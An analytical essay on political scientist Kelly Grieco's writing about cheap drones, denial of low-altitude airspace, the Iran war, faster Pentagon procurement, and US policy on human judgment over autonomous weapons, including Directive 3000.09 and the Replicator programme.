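# Kelly Grieco on military autonomy, AI-enabled weapons and human control in warfare

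## Kelly Grieco's work and the terms of the debate

Kelly A. Grieco is a political scientist at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, who writes about airpower, drones and how armed forces change. Some of this work bears on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how far armed forces should go with these weapons and who is responsible for what they do. Grieco approaches the debate through military strategy, and usually writes about who controls the air and what it takes to do so.

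Grieco earned her doctorate at MIT and taught at the Air Command and Staff College, where the US Air Force educates mid-career officers. She was a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council before joining the Stimson Center's programme on US grand strategy. Her Stimson staff profile, *Kelly A. Grieco*, also lists an adjunct post at Georgetown University and a fellowship at a Marine Corps University centre.

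Grieco's views on autonomy appear in essays, academic work and remarks to reporters. She wrote much of her work on drones and air control with Maximilian Bremer, an Air Force officer, so its claims are his as well as hers. Her prize-winning academic paper "Can Drones Coerce?" also has a co-author. A 2025 essay in The New York Times is relevant to how quickly the United States should adopt new weapons.

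Much of Grieco's work is about cheap drones in large numbers, and much less of it is about machines selecting targets. In *What the Iran War Reveals about American Airpower*, the abstract of a talk due at MIT on 2 December, Grieco (2026) argued that Iran used large numbers of dispersed, mobile missiles and drones to deny the United States the air littoral, the airspace below the heights where fighters and bombers usually fly. Her argument in the abstract does not depend on whether any of these weapons could select a target. Numbers and machine targeting are separate issues, since a thousand drones flown by a thousand pilots would be a serious problem without any machine targeting, and even a single missile involves machine targeting if it picks its own ship.

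### Where the human decision falls

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Each drone could then correct its flight path after losing its radio link, recognise and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate by itself on impact. Different kinds of drone can be compared by supposing that each attacks the same bomber parked on the tarmac.

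With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video feed and steers all the way to the target. The pilot can still turn away until the final seconds if mechanics walk into view. But the drone depends on a radio link, and if the defenders jam it, the pilot loses the drone.

The crew of a pre-programmed one-way attack drone, such as Iran's Shahed-136, instead chooses the target before launch, possibly hours before the explosion. They enter coordinates, and the drone flies there and destroys itself. If the target was a parked bomber that has since left, the drone hits empty concrete. The flight is largely automated, but people choose the target, so knowing that a drone flew itself reveals very little about what a machine decided.

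In Just Security's account of the Spiderweb drones, an operator approves a particular bomber as the target, and software can then guide the drone the rest of the way. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target), worked similarly. Operators flew most of the mission and gave up control for the final dive. The human decision comes late and concerns a specific target, but the operator may not be able to reverse it once the link is lost.

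An autonomous weapon would reach the airfield with something closer to a description of a target than a specific target. A commander decides to release it against bombers in a given area for a given time. Software then finds an aircraft, classifies it as a bomber and attacks. Nobody has approved the attack on that particular aircraft, and unless someone is supervising, nobody can notice if the software has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

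Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator, though this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon. The evidence is weaker still for the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

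Drones are hard to classify as autonomous or not, partly because the same aircraft can fit either description. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. On that account, whether the Altius is autonomous depends on how its users choose to run it, which an outside observer can't tell from the hardware.

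### Human in the loop, human on the loop

People usually describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted or slow, an in-the-loop drone over the airfield does nothing, while an on-the-loop drone attacks the bomber.

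The Pentagon uses different terms. "Human in the loop" roughly matches its "semi-autonomous weapon", which is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The match is inexact because a semi-autonomous missile may be impossible to recall after launch. "Human on the loop" is closest to the Pentagon's "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which it still classes as an autonomous weapon, with human supervision as an added safeguard.

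It is unclear how much of a safeguard human supervision provides. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that supervision fails under realistic conditions because people tend to trust a machine's output and the machine works faster than they can think. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence, but five seconds is little time to study a video feed.

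A more basic difficulty is that supervision needs a working radio link. The same paper treats lost communications as the strongest military case for autonomy, since a drone that needs a person's permission becomes useless under jamming. But jamming also prevents anyone from calling an autonomous drone back. Lost communications are therefore the basis for arguments both for and against autonomy, and using different terms doesn't resolve that conflict.

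### Software that recommends targets

AI decision-support systems, unlike autonomous weapons, find, rank or recommend targets but leave the formal decision to a person. At the imagined airfield, such a program might search satellite images overnight and give a commander a list of twelve bombers. The commander approves the list, and pilots in ordinary aircraft carry out the strike. No autonomous weapon has taken part, but software has strongly influenced which targets were hit.

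Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked for or advised the Pentagon, make this distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They divide a military operation into the decision to start it, the choice of targets during it, and the use of particular weapons against those targets. Decision-support software belongs to the second part. Their example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch.

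Software that only recommends targets can still do harm. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz discussed the danger of commanders trusting such software too much, which the programme's introduction ranked above the danger from killer drones. Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, so he could be expected to have some confidence in that policy. His background gives the concern about software more weight, because the policy covers weapon systems and a program that recommends targets is not one.

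### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest publicly available version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

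Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and foreign leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The Pentagon's directive did not contain the phrase even before its 2023 reissue, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, and it did not ban autonomous weapons either. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published an annotated copy and noted that the wording on human judgment had not changed.

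The directive does require extensive testing and paperwork. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. Operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. Those officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed it.

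The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only equipment, not people, as targets. A base facing a wave of Shahed drones could therefore use a system that selects which drones to shoot down while an operator watches, even if no senior official had reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

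Two of the directive's terms are vague. One is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. Just Security raises the case of a swarm sent after a formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether hunting down the separate tanks would still carry out the operator's choice or whether the software would by then be choosing targets itself.

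The other is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, and objected that it doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level changes with the setting. They have a point, because a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planner may have all day to consider a parked bomber. Still, outsiders can check very little if officials can apply the standard differently to every weapon.

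These definitions also matter outside the Pentagon. In early 2026 the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the dispute to a mismatch between the company's term "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon systems".

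It is not certain that the 2023 text is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The sentence ordering the update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but does not mention human judgment. The omission may not be significant, since the order leaves the drafting to the Pentagon.

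A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the "compressed" timetable was among the senator's concerns. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline or issued a version without publicity.

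A directive's value also depends on whether the department consistently follows its own rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials acknowledged that these projects do not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not prove that anyone has broken the rules on autonomous weapons, but it weakens the case for taking compliance on trust.

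That leaves three questions about Grieco's own writing: what she expects these weapons to do in battle, how fast she thinks the United States should adopt them, and what she has said about human control specifically, rather than about drones in general.

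## Cheap drones, autonomy and control of low-altitude airspace

Grieco's view of what drones do in battle is based on the idea of the air littoral, which Bremer and Grieco set out in *The Air Littoral* (2021). Grieco's MIT abstract puts the littoral's ceiling at about 15,000 feet. In *Contesting the Air Littoral*, a 2024 article for an Air Force journal, Grieco and Bremer argued that an air force can win control of the air above that ceiling and still be unable to control the air below it.

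Air forces have long faced threats at low altitude. In the 1991 Gulf War, the allied commander declared air supremacy on the tenth day, yet Iraqi guns and short-range heat-seeking missiles caused 71 per cent of the coalition's aircraft losses over the whole war. Over Kosovo, NATO pilots could fly freely only above 15,000 feet. Air forces could tolerate this because their aircraft were fairly safe at high altitude and the enemy could make little use of the airspace below.

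Grieco and Bremer argue that lower prices are part of what has changed. Advances in robotics, AI, microelectronics and 3D printing allow armed forces to fill low airspace with small, cheap weapons that are still lethal. The technology also spreads faster than it used to. Governments paid for stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs and could keep them secret, so the American lead in both lasted nearly three decades. Companies now develop much of the technology in drones for the commercial market. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, buy engines and electronics off the shelf and 3D-print other parts.

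They also argue that, unlike armies, which can stay on the ground they take, aircraft have to return to base. During the race for Tunis in 1942, the Allies flew nearly twice as many sorties as the enemy but could rarely spend more than ten minutes over the battlefield. German dive-bombers waited at nearby bases until the Allied fighters left, then came back and attacked unopposed. Each drone also has to leave soon, but drones can keep the airspace continuously occupied if each one's replacement arrives before it leaves.

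Grieco and Bremer conclude that the side with more cheap drones and missiles increasingly has the advantage in controlling low-altitude airspace, regardless of who controls the skies above. They give the example of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, where Islamic State quadcopters carrying explosives killed or wounded dozens of Iraqi soldiers even though the United States had complete control of the higher airspace.

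In a 2024 report that Grieco and Bremer quote, the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, proposed pairing advanced fighters with uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft" that would disrupt China's defences. Grieco and Bremer answered that this applies new technology to an old plan, since it still assumes that the high-altitude fight is decisive. Their criticism of the emphasis is fair, but they also describe China's long-range missiles as a serious danger at high altitude, and a fleet of small drones would not remove that danger. Both sides want more autonomy and disagree mainly about which aircraft should have it.

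### Air denial over Taiwan and eastern Europe

Grieco and Bremer adapt their strategy of air denial from Julian Corbett, a British naval theorist who argued that no navy could command the whole sea, and that a weaker navy could still stop a stronger one from making good use of it. China would need air superiority to land an army on Taiwan, and Russia would need it to seize territory in the Baltics. The United States and its allies want to keep borders where they are, so they only have to deny the attacker air superiority. One study that Grieco and Bremer cite found that modern amphibious operations without air superiority succeeded just 14 per cent of the time.

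They propose a layered defence. Long-range missiles, jamming and cyberattacks would cover the high-altitude approaches, while thousands of guns, shoulder-fired missiles, rockets and drones would defend the air littoral below. Some drones would work like the barrage balloons of the Second World War, blocking part of the sky and forcing attacking aircraft into narrow corridors where other weapons can reach them.

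Drones would also threaten the invasion fleet. Chinese commanders could shoot them down and run short of anti-air missiles, or ignore them and leave the ships open to attack from several directions. One small drone is unlikely to sink a ship, but a large group might disable the ship's sensors, communications and engines.

The war in Ukraine gives this some support. Grieco and Bremer quote Ukrainian drone operators who said in 2024 that anyone moving between the lines was likely to die and that nobody knew how to advance. Others doubted that this was a revolution. CNAS described drones in Ukraine as an evolution in 2024, and the drone-warfare scholar James Patton Rogers told Neuman and Lonsdorf (2026), in *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare*, that the result was a "brutal attritional stalemate". That is a good reason to doubt that drones win wars, but a weaker objection to air denial,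 because a defender using that strategy hopes for roughly that outcome.

### Keeping a hundred drones in the air

Grieco and Bremer expect "autonomous swarms" to join the waves of drones soon. Their main evidence is a 2023 swarm test by China's National University of Defense Technology, which they cite from The Wall Street Journal. The swarm overcame jamming, restored its communications links, and then found and destroyed a target with loitering munitions, all without help from a human operator. If that account is right, the swarm acted as an autonomous weapon. But a test with test jamming signals is little evidence of whether such a swarm could tell a troopship from a ferry in a real war. Grieco and Bremer use the test to show where China is investing and do not discuss who should approve such an attack.

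Autonomy also matters for a more mundane reason, which a small calculation can illustrate. The figures here are invented, since Grieco and Bremer give no flight or turnaround times. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes. It spends five minutes getting to its station, 30 minutes there and five minutes coming back, and then needs 20 minutes on the ground for a fresh battery and a check. The whole cycle takes an hour, so the number of drones needed to keep 100 on station is:

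100 × (60 ÷ 30) = 200 drones

About 133 of the 200 drones are in the air at any moment, including those flying out or back. With one pilot per flying drone, that means 133 pilots on duty, or about 400 a day in three eight-hour shifts, before allowing for breaks or illness. If one person could supervise 20 drones, each shift would need seven people.

Doubling the ground time to 40 minutes would raise the number of drones needed to 267 but leave the number of pilots unchanged. An air force can buy more drones, but each additional one in the air needs another trained person and another working radio link. Grieco and Bremer touch on this when they write that younger airmen understand "one-to-many" relations between people and machines better than senior pilots do.

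The same example shows why the drones must be cheap. At 200 flights an hour, losing a drone on 5 per cent of flights would mean losing ten drones an hour and 240 a day, more than the entire fleet. "Cheap" covers a wide range of prices. An Air Force official proposed watching the Taiwan Strait with drones costing about $500,000 each. Two hundred of those would cost $100 million, less than the $130 million that Neuman and Lonsdorf give for one Global Hawk surveillance drone, but replacing 240 a day would cost an unsustainable $120 million daily.

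None of this requires a machine to choose targets. Software that flies the drone, holds its position and brings it home would remove most of the need for pilots, and a person could still approve each attack. Machine targeting becomes necessary only when jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator and the drone must still attack, for example to hit ships that have moved since launch.

Grieco and Bremer's claims depend on autonomy to very different degrees. Drones can use up an enemy's missiles through numbers alone. Constantly rotating drones on a large scale requires automated flight, and in practice so does the chain of relay drones they propose as a backup for satellites. Only the swarm that keeps fighting after it loses contact needs to be an autonomous weapon. Bremer and Grieco (2026) later called for automated flight again in *Iran’s Asymmetric Counterair Campaign*, urging the Air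 Force to build uncrewed aircraft to supplement its refuelling tankers and radar aircraft, which do not carry out attacks.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Cheap drones can hurt the defender even when they miss, because stopping them costs money. In their 2024 article, Grieco and Bremer compared the $2.1 million missiles that American warships fired in the Red Sea with Houthi drones costing as little as a few thousand dollars. They also cited a report that stopping Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, which involved about 300 drones and missiles, cost at least ten times as much as launching it.

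Grieco made a more detailed estimate when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran began firing at the Gulf states. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* reproduced her figures for the first days of attacks on the United Arab Emirates:

| | Iran's spending | UAE's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Drones (541 fired, 506 shot down) | $11–27 million | $253–759 million |
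| Ballistic missiles (165 fired, 152 shot down) | $165–330 million | $1.2–1.52 billion |

Grieco concluded that the UAE spent roughly $20 to $28 on shooting down drones for every $1 that Iran spent on them. News outlets repeated this ratio widely, but her estimates allow a wider range. The ratio roughly pairs her low estimate for one side with her low estimate for the other, and high with high. If Iran's drones cost as much as her high estimate and the UAE's interceptors as little as her low one, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1, while the opposite combination gives about 70 to 1. Her main point holds because the defender spends far more in every case.

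On these figures, ballistic missiles rather than drones accounted for most of the UAE's interception costs. The cost ratio also leaves out the value of what the interceptors protected, such as a refinery or a block of flats. Grieco acknowledged that the UAE had to intercept, but she worried more about supply, since the best interceptors take years to make and the Gulf states, Israel and the United States were all drawing on the same production lines. The attacks continued, and CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted 1,422 drones and 246 missiles against the UAE between 1 and 8 March.

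The obvious answer to cheap drones is cheaper interceptors. The Express Tribune (2026) put the cost of an American guided rocket at about $28,000 a shot, close to the $20,000 to $50,000 that Grieco assumed for an Iranian Shahed. Ukraine has $1,000 interceptor drones that the Pentagon wants to buy (Livingstone, 2026). At that price, a defender could fire several at each Shahed and still spend less than the attacker.

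Grieco largely accepts this. In *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences*, she told Middle East Eye that Ukraine had found it unsustainable to fire Patriot missiles at Shaheds and had turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun. She and Bremer have since recommended buying interceptor drones, including from Ukraine, though they called this and other quick fixes "palliatives". Still, cheap interceptors weaken their 2024 prediction that air denial would remain cheaper than air superiority for the foreseeable future.

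How much they weaken it is unclear. Thomas Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that Shaheds are not very hard to kill but are hard to see, because they fly low and may appear over the horizon late. A $1,000 interceptor still needs sensors to find its target. Attackers are also adapting by using faster Shaheds. Williams reported in *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* (October 2026) that one manufacturer was planning rocket- or jet-powered interceptors to catch them. Those interceptors may well cost more.

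### The Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran has become Grieco's main test of the theory. In the abstract for her MIT talk of 2 December, she argued that two standard beliefs about airpower failed in that war. The first is that air superiority allows an air force to bomb strategic targets until the enemy makes concessions. The second is that any remaining low-flying threats are a matter of protecting bases and people, and no longer part of the contest for the air. In her account, the United States held the blue skies and struck everything it wanted to, including Iran's senior leaders, but Iran was not paralysed, did not give in, and kept the Strait of Hormuz closed by denying the air littoral.

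Grieco and Bremer reported in *The Strait of Hormuz offers a lesson in air denial* (Air Force Times, 2026) that four weeks into the war, the United States had hit more than 10,000 targets and destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences. Iran had struck more than 20 commercial ships, killing at least seven sailors, and shipping traffic had almost stopped.

Their explanation is largely about distance. In *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they argued that Iranian strikes on bases in the Gulf pushed American aircraft and carriers back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. From there the United States could still bomb Iran but could not keep constant watch over a 21-mile strait where a drone could reach a tanker within minutes. They wanted the Pentagon to buy drones that can stay airborne for long periods, aircraft that carry many weapons,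 mobile air defences and cheap interceptors.

Later events supported one of Grieco's early warnings. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 95 per cent. Grieco told Neuman and Lonsdorf that Iran might have lost its drones or changed its tactics. Four months later Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz, and Finley and Amiri (2026), in *US and Iran dig in over the Strait of Hormuz*, reported that the two sides were again bombing every day to control it.

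David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and dean of the Mitchell Institute, made the main case against her reading in *Altitude is not strategy, over Iran or elsewhere*. He argued that existing doctrine already covers low-flying threats and that dividing the air by height obscures who is responsible for what. A single attack might combine a cruise missile at 100 feet with a fighter at 30,000. He also accused Bremer and Grieco of a double standard for counting Iran's missiles and drones as airpower while blaming American air forces for a failure that also involved the Navy and others. In a second article, *The “Air Littoral” Does Not Solve the Low-Altitude Problem* (2026), he added that nobody had assigned the Air Force to reopen the strait.

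Part of this dispute is only about a word. Deptula agrees that the threat is serious and wants many of the same cheap defences, alongside advanced aircraft. According to Laird (2026), in *The Air Littoral Is a Maritime Problem Too*, Bremer and Grieco replied that they meant the air littoral only as a seam where different kinds of control meet, never as a separate domain. Their answer on responsibility is stronger. In April they pointed out that Air Force doctrine defines air superiority as stopping air and missile threats from interfering with friendly forces at sea as well as in the air. By that definition, the United States did not have air superiority over the strait, regardless of whose job it was to reopen it.

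It is harder to show that drones and missiles kept the strait closed. Mark Cancian (2026), in *With Hormuz in the spotlight, the Navy can do better*, called the closure a naval failure. He noted that speedboats had also damaged merchant ships and that mines had forced traffic into a few cleared channels. By his account, no American warship had been damaged by August, yet traffic was at about 10 per cent of normal because shipowners, insurers and crews judged the trip too dangerous.

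*The Price of Doubt*, published by the maritime security centre CIMSEC, develops this point. American ships had a near-perfect interception record, but insurers cared about the chance that a single drone would get through and about when the threat would end. Container traffic through Suez had fallen by about 75 per cent during the Houthi attacks and had not recovered when the attacks paused. This partly supports Grieco's case, because it explains how a few cheap weapons can defeat a very good defence. But it also suggests that Iran may not have needed large numbers, since a few mines and an occasional missile might have frightened insurers almost as much.

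Iran's denial of low airspace was also incomplete. Army Recognition's *US confirms air superiority in Iran* reported that American A-10 attack jets and Apache helicopters, which often fly low, had met no fire from air defences. Iran most clearly denied the use of the water. This is a looser kind of air denial than the 2024 article described, where the main aim was to stop an enemy's air force. It also complicates the article's claim that the new technology favours the United States as a defender of existing borders, because Iran used that technology to shut a sea route that Washington wanted open. China might do the same around Taiwan. Bremer and Grieco warned in April that China could copy Iran's attacks on American air bases on a far larger scale.

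The abstract's suggestion that Iran ended the war on its own terms is the weakest part. A draft agreement in early July seemed to favour Iran, but by mid-July Iran had shut the strait again and the United States had reimposed its blockade, as Alashray, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Iran threatens to block more vital seaways as Trump orders renewed blockade*. In late August, Al Majalla's *The US is learning the wrong lessons in Iran* still described the conflict as far from over.

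The war adds little to the case for autonomous weapons. Hitting a moving tanker probably takes more than a Shahed's usual preset coordinates, but a person could provide the extra guidance instead of a sensor. Bremer and Grieco describe Iran's advantages as low prices, large numbers and a coastline next to the strait.

### Whether drones can coerce

Grieco had earlier been sceptical about what drones can achieve politically. In "Can Drones Coerce?" (2021), she and J. Wesley Hutto asked whether armed drones can make terrorists change their behaviour rather than just kill them. According to the abstract, which appears in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), coercion requires the target to find resistance too damaging, and also to understand the demand, believe the threat, and trust that the strikes will stop if it complies.

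Grieco and Hutto found that armed drones are good at inflicting harm, because they can watch people constantly and kill them at little risk to the attacker. The same features make drones worse at other parts of coercion. For instance, a state that risks no pilots may not seem very committed, and people under constant surveillance have little reason to believe that giving in will make them safe. They concluded that armed drones are "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism".

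This finding concerns remotely operated drones used to watch and strike particular militants, not one-way attack drones or autonomous weapons. It does not contradict Grieco's later view that Iran's drones put heavy pressure on Washington, and her earlier framework may help explain that pressure. Iran's demand was fairly clear, its attacks on ships made the threat believable, and it let some vessels through, often for a large fee. Shipowners could therefore see that Iran could hold its fire when it got what it wanted. Grieco and Hutto thought armed drones failed to give this kind of assurance.

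## Faster adoption and competition with China

If large numbers of cheap weapons can deny an enemy control of the air, it matters how quickly a country can build and field them. In their February 2025 New York Times essay *Reimagining the American War Machine*, Bremer and Grieco argued that the United States was far too slow, mainly because of how the Pentagon thinks about risk.

Armed forces have to choose weapons for wars that may be a decade away. The Pentagon usually handles this uncertainty by improving what it already has, for example by fitting new technology to a crewed aircraft or building a larger warship. Bremer and Grieco argued that building on what worked before is safe only if the old ways of fighting can still win. A weapon that takes more than ten years to develop may work as planned and still be wrong for the war in which it is used. Grieco told The Cipher Brief, a national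 security news site, that the Pentagon tries to eliminate risk and so fails to notice the risk it creates by "doing the same thing the same way".

They proposed instead that the Pentagon buy many kinds of system from many companies in small numbers, test them in the field with the people who would use them, order more of whatever worked and drop the rest. In the same interview, Bremer said that slow, careful procurement suits an aircraft that will fly for 50 years, but that it makes no sense to spend five years removing the risk from one that will be obsolete in a year.

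Some invented numbers show the appeal. Suppose that any new design has a 30 per cent chance of proving useful in war. If the Pentagon backs ten designs instead of one, the chance that at least one is useful rises from 30 per cent to:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

This assumes the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten rely on the same kind of radio link and the enemy learns to jam it, they will all fail together. The plan also needs factories that can expand quickly once a design succeeds, which the United States largely lacked.

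### Ukraine, China and the Marines' quadcopters

Bremer and Grieco took Ukraine as their model. More than 200 companies there, along with hundreds of smaller firms and volunteers, were making hundreds of thousands of small drones a month. Engineers worked directly with soldiers at the front, and the military reportedly introduced drones with new capabilities every few weeks. American companies made 5,000 to 6,000 small drones a month, compared with more than 100,000 in China.

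They also recalled that in 2016 the head of the Marine Corps promised every squad a quadcopter by the end of the following year. Eight years later the Marines were still working on it. Grieco told The Cipher Brief that she had asked Marine infantry commanders and that only some had the quadcopters. She blamed the lack of a domestic drone industry and the military's reluctance to let ordinary troops experiment.

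The production figures are rough. The essay attributes the American and Chinese figures to "some analysts". Taken at face value, the figures could mean that Ukraine was making more small drones than China, which Grieco said produced 80 to 90 per cent of most drones in use, but they probably count different things. The essay also says that China acquires new weapons five times faster than the United States, but doesn't explain how anyone measured this. The Marines' quadcopters are better evidence of slow American acquisition, because a small quadcopter is neither exotic nor very expensive.

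Grieco told The Cipher Brief that small drones may matter less in the Pacific than in Europe because forces in the Pacific need longer range. A quadcopter that flies a few miles could help troops on Taiwan defend a beach, but it could not reach the island from Guam. She thought Americans fixated on particular weapons when the broader lessons of Ukraine were about contesting the air, having enough of everything and adapting to jamming. She also thought new technology needed doctrine and tactics, which troops could help develop by trying it out.

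### The limits on autonomous weapons

The essay mentions American restrictions on autonomous weapons only once, when it describes China as "building lethal A.I. and autonomous systems on which this country imposes limits". Both parts of this claim are broadly accurate. China's 2023 swarm test is evidence that it is building such systems, though not that it has put them into service. The United States limits them through the testing and review rules in Directive 3000.09.

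Those rules are weaker than the ban that many readers might infer from the essay's wording. The contrast is also incomplete, because the essay does not cover what rules China applies to its own weapons.

Bremer and Grieco's recommendations cover what the Pentagon buys, from whom and how fast, and do not include lifting the limits. They come closest to that when they praise Ukraine's "faster approvals" of new technology, and their essay notes that Ukraine's AI-enabled drones attack after human approval.

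Speed could still weaken the safeguards. If engineers rewrite a drone's targeting software every few weeks, a test in January may not reliably predict how the drone behaves in March. The essay does not discuss this. Bremer told The Cipher Brief that people learn to trust autonomous systems by using them, preferably for harmless jobs first. That may build trust, but a drone's reliability in scanning farmland is not evidence that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

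### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon had already tried to move faster with the Replicator initiative, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched in August 2023. It aimed to counter China's military build-up by fielding thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Grieco told The Cipher Brief that Replicator was too small. She described it as tens of thousands of drones, when Ukraine was using millions a year, and said that most of the money still went to small numbers of expensive bombers, submarines and aircraft carriers.

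Her estimate of Replicator was generous. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that the initiative had delivered hundreds of systems by about the deadline, though a former manager said thousands more were on contract. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and Sherman put the cost of the first phase at about $1 billion over two years. They wrote that it was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they could not say whether it met its goal.

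Some of the problems were technical. Responsible Statecraft, summarising an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reported that some systems were unreliable and that others were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. Bremer and Grieco's proposal faces the same problem, because each additional type of drone makes that software harder to write.

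### Drone budgets and a new command

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) noted that the group had just $225.9 million in the 2026 budget. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, which Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, broke down as follows:

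| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Collaborative autonomy, which lets different drones work together, makes up only about 8 per cent of the request. Most of the money would pay for equipment, defence and supply.

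In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for about $50 billion more as a one-off investment, but Congress may not agree. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, Freedberg (2026) quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said that without extra money the department would consider giving up some "exquisite" weapons for cheap autonomous ones. Grieco had called for a shift in that direction but acknowledged that the country might still need its bombers and carriers.

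A separate $1 billion programme is meant to supply about 340,000 small drones over two years, or about 14,000 a month. That is more than twice the monthly American output that Bremer and Grieco gave in 2025, but at most a seventh of their figure for China. The Hoover Institution put Ukraine's production in 2025 at 4.5 million drones, or about 375,000 a month, which is more than the American programme would buy in two years.

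The Pentagon chooses drone suppliers through contests called Gauntlets, which resemble the method in the essay. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that after the second contest, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers. But Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the winners of the first contest were delivering late because they could not get enough parts. Pilots usually steer these drones remotely, so buying more of them does not in itself let machines choose targets.

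The deliveries to American forces in the Middle East also had less to do with autonomous attack than headlines suggested. According to Pentagon figures in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of the systems were for stopping enemy drones and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

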